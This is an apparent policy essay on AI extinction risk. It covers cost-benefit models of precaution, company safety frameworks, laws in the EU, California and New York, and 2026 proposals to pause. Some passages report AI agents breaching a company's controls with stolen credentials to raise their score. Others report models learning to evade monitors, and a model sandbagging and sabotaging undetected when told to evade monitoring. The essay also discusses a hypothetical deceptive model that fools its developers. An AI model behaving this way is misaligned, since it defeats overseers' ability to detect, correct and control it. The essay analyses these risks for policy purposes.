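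The events of July showed that agents could defeat one company's controls, that they would do so for a better score, and that a leading AI company could give them the chance by mistake. This is evidence about all three conditions, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still treated the evidence from current systems as early evidence about separate abilities, not proof that these systems could cause a full loss of control. Bengio and colleagues stress that to cause one, a system would have to combine many abilities over a long period in the real world while people tried to stop it.

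The assumption that misalignment will stay the same while capability grows is the least certain part of the argument. Developers are already changing their training because of the July incident, which could make the next models better behaved. It could also teach them to hide their cheating. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising such behaviour sometimes produces models that evade monitoring. Either result would look like progress in a test. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, so it matters a lot whether the new training reduces cheating or teaches models to hide it.

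More capable systems would also be harder to investigate. The three investigators spent about $400,000 worth of computing on AI models to help them read the July transcripts. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, reports that one of these models did not identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. Another model's output suggested that even the first model's account was too harsh, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

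Even current systems' abilities are hard to measure. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models quickly solve the test tasks that are possible, while impossible tasks usually reveal very little. A company could therefore train a model capable of a lasting rogue deployment without having a test that detects this capability.

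## Models of how much precaution the risk justifies

A precaution against extinction is worth taking if the reduction in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of what would be lost, exceeds the precaution's cost (Δ*p* × *V* > *C*). People who apply this test to AI get very different answers depending on their assumptions. Under some assumptions, unlimited wealth doesn't justify a 3% chance of extinction, while under others, much longer lives justify a 95% chance.

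US government agencies usually value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. This figure reflects what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they pay $10 million in total to save one life on average.

Suppose a testing programme would lower the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9%. That is worth 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000, to each American, and $3.4 trillion to a population of 340 million. A programme costing $1 trillion would be well worth its cost. If it lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the benefit would be $340 billion and the programme would not be worthwhile. The calculation depends on the reduction in risk, not the initial 5%, so estimates of the overall risk like Carlsmith's aren't enough to show whether a particular precaution is worthwhile. The cost also includes any benefits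 people lose because AI arrives later.

### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a society that can adopt advanced AI now or never. Consumption per person grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it, but adopting AI carries a one-time chance that everyone dies. If *U* is the total expected well-being on each path, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI).

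How much precaution the risk justifies depends on how much people value getting richer. Jones uses a standard utility function, *u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>/(1−*γ*), where *c* is consumption and *γ* measures risk aversion. Doubling your consumption halves the value of your next dollar when *γ* is 1, where the function becomes logarithmic, and cuts it to a quarter when *γ* is 2. For any *γ* above 1, utility stays below *ū* no matter how rich people get.

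Jones chose *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, roughly the American figure. If *γ* is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, this gives *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. People's utility today is 6 out of a possible 7, so infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain. Each later year counts about 2% less than the one before, partly because 1% of people die each year. Infinite wealth starting today is then worth 7/0.02 = 350, and ordinary growth is worth 350 − 1/0.04 = 325. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/350, or about 7%.

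| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The last two columns assume that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This makes a big difference because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. With infinite wealth and *γ* = 2, the total rises from 350 to 7/0.015 ≈ 467, and the acceptable risk rises to 30%.

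That result relies heavily on an unfair comparison, because in the model the death rate never improves without advanced AI. Ordinary medicine or narrower AI tools could provide some of the same gains without the same danger. Jones acknowledges that the choice between developing advanced AI now and never developing it also leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model and, after fixing a coding error in August 2025, found cases in which pausing was best.

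### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway. Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

In his baseline, he assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best level averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending did little good. Gilson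 (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

The baseline result seems inconsistent with Jones's inputs. He values eliminating the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40% of one year's GDP. His formula seems to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' protection.

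If you count all ten years, no spending is worthwhile at a 1% risk unless it works better than Jones assumes. At a 5% risk, spending a year's GDP would be worthwhile, because it would remove 1.25 percentage points of risk, which is worth about one and a half years' GDP. So spending huge sums is justified only if the risk is higher or safety research is more effective than in Jones's baseline. Cheap measures that work well could still be worthwhile at a 1% risk.

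### The human cost of delay

Superintelligence might cure diseases and ageing, in which case delaying it would mean that people die whom it could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts these deaths as a harm of delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

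Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it at once therefore increases their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

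These figures again assume a choice between now and never. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows the best delay in the simplest version of this model.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
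| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk is 5% and each year of research removes 10% of the remaining risk, waiting a year makes the launch only half a percentage point safer, while 2.5% of people die in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile at higher risks because the same percentage cut removes more risk. It is least useful when research barely reduces the risk, and a long wait is unnecessary when research reduces it very quickly.

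However, a yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by dividing 1 by the 40 years that people have left, but only about 0.76% of the world's population (62 million people) dies each year, because most people alive today are not close to death. In his model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after launch and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using 0.76% instead of 2.5% lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but 2.5% still clearly biases the model towards speed.

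In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is usually to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once people can study the actual system. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work into secret military projects or to less careful countries. The old and the sick gain the most from speed, while healthy young people lose less by waiting. He doesn't think the paper supports any particular policy by itself.

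The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper reckless. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a heart patient, who decides for themselves, whoever launches superintelligence decides for everybody. Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom, replying online to a similar criticism, said that working out what is good for people is a separate question from who should decide. That is fair, but it means the surgery comparison doesn't show that anyone has the right to launch superintelligence.

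### Counting future generations

In both Jones's and Bostrom's main models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same risk either way. But if 10% of people die, the rest can have children and rebuild, whereas extinction also prevents every later generation from existing.

Suppose delaying superintelligence by a year results in 62 million more deaths. If only the 8.2 billion people alive now count, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a trillion future people count equally, it has to lower the risk by only about 0.006 points.

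Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In 2013 he wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In his 2026 paper, he leaves future generations for later work. Häggström dislikes this omission, but he also worried in 2016 that politicians might take the millionth-of-a-point calculation literally. If the future is valuable enough, this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice, even when nobody can tell whether it lowers the risk at all.

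Caring about the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives later years more weight, the acceptable extinction risk in exchange for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at *γ* = 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. This strange result depends on treating a larger population with longer lives as a gain big enough to justify risking the lives of everyone who might ever live.

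Delay also leaves humanity exposed to other threats, such as nuclear war. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting is worthwhile only while it improves the odds of surviving AI faster than these other threats reduce the chance of surviving at all. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. In the model, selfish people should accept more risk, because they have less time to wait.

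### Comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Some advocates of stricter rules ask why AI should be allowed to be more dangerous than other industries, instead of using these models. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, told the Chinese news site The Paper in October 2026 that aviation, medicine and nuclear power accept risks far below 1%, sometimes as low as 0.001%. He contrasted this with the 20% chance of catastrophe that some leading AI researchers have suggested.

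A percentage like this means little without a unit. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so a 0.001% risk per flight would mean about one crash every day. Aircraft designers aim to keep the chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A 5% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years is about 0.5% a year, which is 50 times the threshold for unacceptable risk and 5,000 times the threshold for broadly acceptable risk.

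There are good reasons not to apply these limits directly to AI. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear plant from decades of experience with pumps, valves and reactors, but the 5% for AI is a personal judgment. Other power sources can replace a nuclear plant, while some benefits of advanced AI may have no substitute. Doctors also perform operations with a 5% risk of death when the alternative is worse.

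Other differences suggest that the limits for AI should be stricter. Nearly everyone exposed to superintelligence would be like people living near a nuclear plant, who have not chosen its risks the way a patient chooses surgery. Unlike extinction, even the worst nuclear accident would leave people alive to learn from it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that ordinary risk assessment fails if the harm is extinction, because the severity can look infinite and even a tiny chance then seems intolerable. It recommends the British principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. This approach avoids infinite numbers, but somebody still has to decide how much a reduction in extinction risk is worth.

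AI companies often use a different standard, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. They don't agree on the baseline. If it is whatever rivals have already released, ten companies could each add a little risk and truthfully call their own contribution small while the total keeps growing. Nuclear power, by contrast, has a fixed limit. The comparison with other industries is a good argument for setting a fixed limit for AI too, but we can't use it to determine what that limit should be.

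### What can be measured

Some of the disagreement is moral. No experiment can settle how much future generations count, or whether anyone may gamble with other people's lives. Economists can partly measure the value of a life and risk aversion by studying how people trade money against small dangers, but they have never observed people choosing between infinite wealth and extinction.

The most useful thing to measure is probably how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants to limit both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and the delay to its development. In one example, the most capable model is 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months, the work takes about 17 months, within the 30 available.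 If research is half as productive, the work takes about 34 months, and the regulator can't keep to both limits.

A policy that only just keeps to both would carry an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and would lose customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% is an illustrative estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. Researchers can measure smaller things, such as how much a new training method reduces cheating. OpenAI's repeat of the July test was such an experiment. It is much harder to know how a fall in cheating would affect the chance of extinction.

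Partial evidence can improve decisions. In one version of Bostrom's model, people don't know how dangerous a system is, but they run safety tests while they wait. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones beat the best fixed delay in all eight scenarios he tried. The gains were small, at most 3.6%, partly because he assumed the tests were infrequent and not very sensitive. The gains also depend on developers being willing to stop when a system fails a test.

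## Company rules and laws that tighten as models become more capable

AI developers mostly write their own rules for whether to stop when a system fails a test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that ties precautions to what a model can do. The European Union, California and New York have made parts of this approach compulsory, but only the EU gave a regulator the power to take a model off the market.

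The frameworks all work in roughly the same way. The company chooses a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests new models to see whether they reach it. If a model does, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the release or, at the highest thresholds, stops development.

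People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on a rule that tightens as models become more capable, because someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away loses little by promising precautions for it now. But the rule protects people only if the threshold for stricter precautions is set below the level at which models become dangerous, tests detect when a model reaches that threshold, the safeguards work, and the company keeps its promise.

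### Anthropic's promise to pause

METR first proposed such policies, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

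Anthropic loosened the details over the next two years but kept the promise. In October 2024 it began requiring full tests every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. It also admitted some small lapses, including tests that were three days late. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that so few employees could steal a model that these insiders barely affected the risk.

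By early 2026, it was becoming harder to tell from tests whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the stricter industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.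 Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It also commits to delaying them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, in which case it will match those safeguards. But if Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months away from such a model, and one rival is careless, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. A race would also be most dangerous in that situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

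The argument for the change is reasonable up to a point, because one company's pause may do little good if its rivals catch up within months. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a report on the risks of its models, published every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks its competitors already pose, it has to say so, and its board and an independent trust have to approve the report. Once a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, any report with important redactions must also go to an outside reviewer who has no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism. Anthropic can still take a large risk under these rules, but it is harder to do so quietly.

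That threshold has been difficult to define. Models cross it if they replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would bring the gain of two normal years, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

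In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. This makes sense if the aim is to detect an intelligence explosion. But that autumn METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. That is almost exactly at the threshold, and the margin of error extends well above and below it.

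### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on automated research and loss of control

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman research agent or a pace, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards.

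A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that this threshold comes too late. Seven months at five times the 2024 pace would bring nearly three years' progress before OpenAI had to stop. The superhuman research agent could trigger the rule sooner, but the framework doesn't specify how to recognise one. The critique also objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. It proposes a halt once METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months. If models can now finish a week's work and the current trend continues, they would reach that point in about eleven months. Outsiders can check this measure more easily, although time horizons are least certain for the longest tasks.

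Even the lower threshold is hard to apply. One of the self-improvement tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used 41 real bugs from research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 78%, below the level that would indicate High capability. Five days after the release, Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. That sounds like more than one assistant per researcher. A day of an agent's work may matter less than a day of an engineer's, but a bug-fixing score can't measure how much less.

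OpenAI has no Critical threshold specifically for loss of control. Its framework lists the ability to survive, copy itself, gain resources and resist shutdown as a subject for further research. If a model develops this ability to a dangerous degree, the listed response is to make it a tracked category, not to halt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, does describe three tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A model in the third tier outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement.

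Google DeepMind was the third leading company to adopt a framework, in May 2024. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is built around Critical Capability Levels. The 2025 versions included a level for models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google couldn't rule out their seriously undermining human control. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the April update merged misalignment and AI research into one area of risk. That seems sensible, because a misaligned model would be most dangerous if it were doing the research that shaped its successors. The update also added Tracked Capability Levels. The reviewer liked these but thought the framework still relied on Google's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

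OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's, makes allowances for competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. In that case, the framework requires OpenAI to confirm what the rival did, announce that it is adjusting its safeguards, keep them stricter than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

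### The first model to reach a Critical threshold

Astra, which reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, shows how these rules work in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be at this level. The company had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks shortly before then, after the attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and cut off many other experiments until they met stricter security rules. AI monitors now watch the model's reasoning and actions, using about 20% as much computing power as the models they watch.

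The run resumed on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The tests gave some reason for confidence. OpenAI based some of them on the July incident, giving models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

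However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor and less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that it had asked for this behaviour and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. But a model's good record is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model has also become better at hiding things.

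OpenAI seems to have been cautious in classifying the model. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on the best-defended targets. The delays and monitoring also cost OpenAI money. But the framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for this level, and smaller training runs continued between the warning and the formal decision. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, but it had not done so by 18 August 2026. OpenAI set the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough while it had a product waiting for release.

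### The laws in Europe, California and New York

GovAI says company frameworks provided a foundation for the main laws on frontier AI. Whether these laws cover a model depends on how much compute was used to train it.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue |
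| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, keep models secure, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
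| Can regulators withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, any general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation of people, and loss of control. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and continue development or release only if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

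The EU's code goes further than either American law because it covers development as well as release. Its main weakness is that the developer still decides what counts as acceptable, although the Commission can now demand information, run its own evaluations of the model and impose fines. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. It makes companies publish a framework and punishes them for breaking it, but it doesn't require any particular level of safety. Companies can also change their framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company subject to all of the law's requirements.

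The law also enforces only some of a company's promises, and the strictest ones are mostly voluntary. OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its promise to halt development at a Critical threshold is in the *Preparedness Framework*, a separate document that OpenAI uses partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also keeps its compliance with SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

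New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025 that would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people. After negotiations with the governor, the final version dropped this ban and followed California's law closely, but added faster reporting and a new state office to oversee it. Illinois passed a transparency law, SB 315, in 2026.

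### Federal orders

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, called for a federal law to override them, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, since that takes Congress or a court. In July 2026 Anthropic's policy still listed SB 53 among the laws it had to comply with.

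A later order by Trump instead gave the federal government a somewhat larger role in overseeing AI. It did not make testing mandatory, and Anthropic's chief executive soon argued that it should have.

### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

In June 2026 Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that called for binding federal rules modelled on those for aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model above a compute threshold in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents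 promptly.

Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws because, he argued, nobody yet knew what to test for. Anthropic's experience with its own policy had also made him wary of detailed rules. He warns that a fixed list of requirements could miss the biggest risks while 95% of a company's compliance effort goes to things that turn out to matter very little. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released earlier in 2026, showed how good AI had become at hacking. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate, and that biological and autonomy risks may follow soon.

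He also expects these rules may not be enough for long. If AI becomes a threat to humanity and not just to public safety, he writes, governments should treat it less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. He doesn't say what those stricter rules would be, because he thinks it's too early to design them. That is a gap, since he also argues that AI can change completely in the years Congress takes to act.

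Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

The charge of entrenchment has some force, though probably because of delay rather than the cost of testing. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would then cost about $140 million, so a $5 million test would add less than 4%. Small companies below the threshold would pay nothing. But if a model stays competitive for only six months, a two-month review would take up a third of that time. Anthropic could keep selling its older models in the meantime, while a newcomer might have nothing else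 to sell.

Regulators might demand much stronger evidence that a model is safe before they allow its open release. The government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. This stricter standard could be justified on safety grounds and still help companies that keep their models closed, such as Anthropic.

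None of this makes the proposal wrong. Drug companies benefit from rules that keep out cheap competitors, but those rules also keep out drugs that don't work. The law could reduce the problem with fixed deadlines for reviews, public funding for tests of new companies' models, and evaluators who don't depend on large developers for their income. Amodei wants limits on the government's power, so that officials can't use it to reward political allies or punish opponents.

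In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also called for shared international standards for testing models and reporting incidents.

### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

All three laws and Amodei's proposal use a compute threshold as the first test of whether their rules apply. Compute is easy to calculate in advance, and a threshold based on it usually leaves out universities and small firms and avoids arguments over which abilities are dangerous. A training run on 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would pass the EU's threshold in about 12 days and California's in about 116.

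The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and California's of 10<sup>26</sup> differ by a factor of ten, and neither is based on evidence that models become dangerous at that level. The relationship between compute and ability also changes over time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, matching a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take less than 10<sup>25</sup> in just over two years, which is below even the EU's threshold. As companies use more compute for everything, the rules would also cover more models that are well behind the frontier.

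Developers can also make a model more dangerous without much more training. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, give a model better tools, let it think for longer before it acts, or run thousands of copies together. The computing power used to run the agents in the July attack would not count towards any of these thresholds.

Lawmakers have anticipated some of this. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate models for other reasons, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027. Companies avoid the problem by basing their frameworks on what models can do, but the rules then depend on tests that models may learn to cheat on.

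Compute therefore works better for deciding which models to inspect than for deciding which are safe. In Amodei's proposal, the compute threshold only triggers the tests, and whether the government steps in depends on the results. Regulators would still need a way to inspect a smaller model that turned out to be unusually capable. The revenue limits in California and New York would make that harder, because a new company with a dangerous model and few customers might avoid most of the duties.

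### Would any of these rules stop a model that threatened extinction?

Suppose a company trains a model that is skilled enough at AI research to design its own successor and at deception to hide its aims. The model behaves well in every test, and the company uses it internally for six months before any public release. This is close to the rogue deployment that Cotra worries about.

California's law would not stop the company. It requires large developers to summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally, and to report critical incidents after they happen. New York's law will work in much the same way. Amodei's proposal would let the government block the model's release, but a block could come too late if the danger began inside the company. The EU's code does cover development, but if the model had fooled its developer, the developer would honestly report that the risk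 was acceptable.

Of these rules, OpenAI's promise to halt development fits this case best, because it applies before release and is triggered by the right kind of capability. It would still fail if OpenAI underestimated the model, decided that its safeguards were good enough or rewrote the rule. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such a model has no dangerous goals, and warns that the model might have tampered with the evidence. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following it alone.

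Fines are also a poor deterrent here. A company that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from being first may accept even a fine of 3% of turnover as a cost of doing business, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. The laws don't set a higher standard for extinction than for smaller catastrophes. In California, a model above the compute threshold faces the same rules whether it might kill 51 people or everyone.

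The rules would do more against a model that was dangerous but not yet good at hiding it. Testing might catch it, monitoring might stop it, and an incident report might warn other companies. The July attack led OpenAI to strengthen its precautions. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described containment during research, alignment tests for internal use, and the usual protections after release. If dangerous abilities develop gradually, these measures could allow more time to respond and help regulators learn what to look for.

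To deal with the harder case, inspectors would need access while a model is still in training, and someone other than its developer would have to be able to stop the work. Anthropic supports part of this in its policy, which says that third parties should ideally decide which companies have to prove their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. Anthropic also wants countries to align their rules, because a company that stops for an inspector in one country could otherwise lose its lead to a company in another.

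## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI development

During 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began asking for a way to slow down together, so that no company would have to stop alone. Anthropic made the first proposal in June, more than a thousand AI company employees signed another in July, and Dario Amodei published a plan in September. All three aimed at pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without fully halting them, so that safety work can keep up.

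### June: an option to pause

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a post by Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who runs its research institute. They warned that AI might soon be able to design and build its own successors, which could make it harder for people to stay in control. Scientific American quotes them as saying that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research and society can keep up.

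Clark and Favaro wanted companies to be able to check that rivals around the world had slowed down, so that nobody could secretly use a pause to get ahead. They were asking for the option to pause, not an immediate pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* notes that Anthropic promised to research the idea and "take actions" towards it, but did not specify the actions. OpenAI had published a different view the day before, that democratic governments should set the rules and no single company should decide the pace of AI.

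The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a simpler rule, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). The company with the best model would let everyone else use it, but would not use it for its own frontier research. Howard didn't want a slowdown, but he argued that a company calling for one could start with itself. The frontier could still advance under this rule if a rival used the model to build a better one.

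### July: the employees' statement

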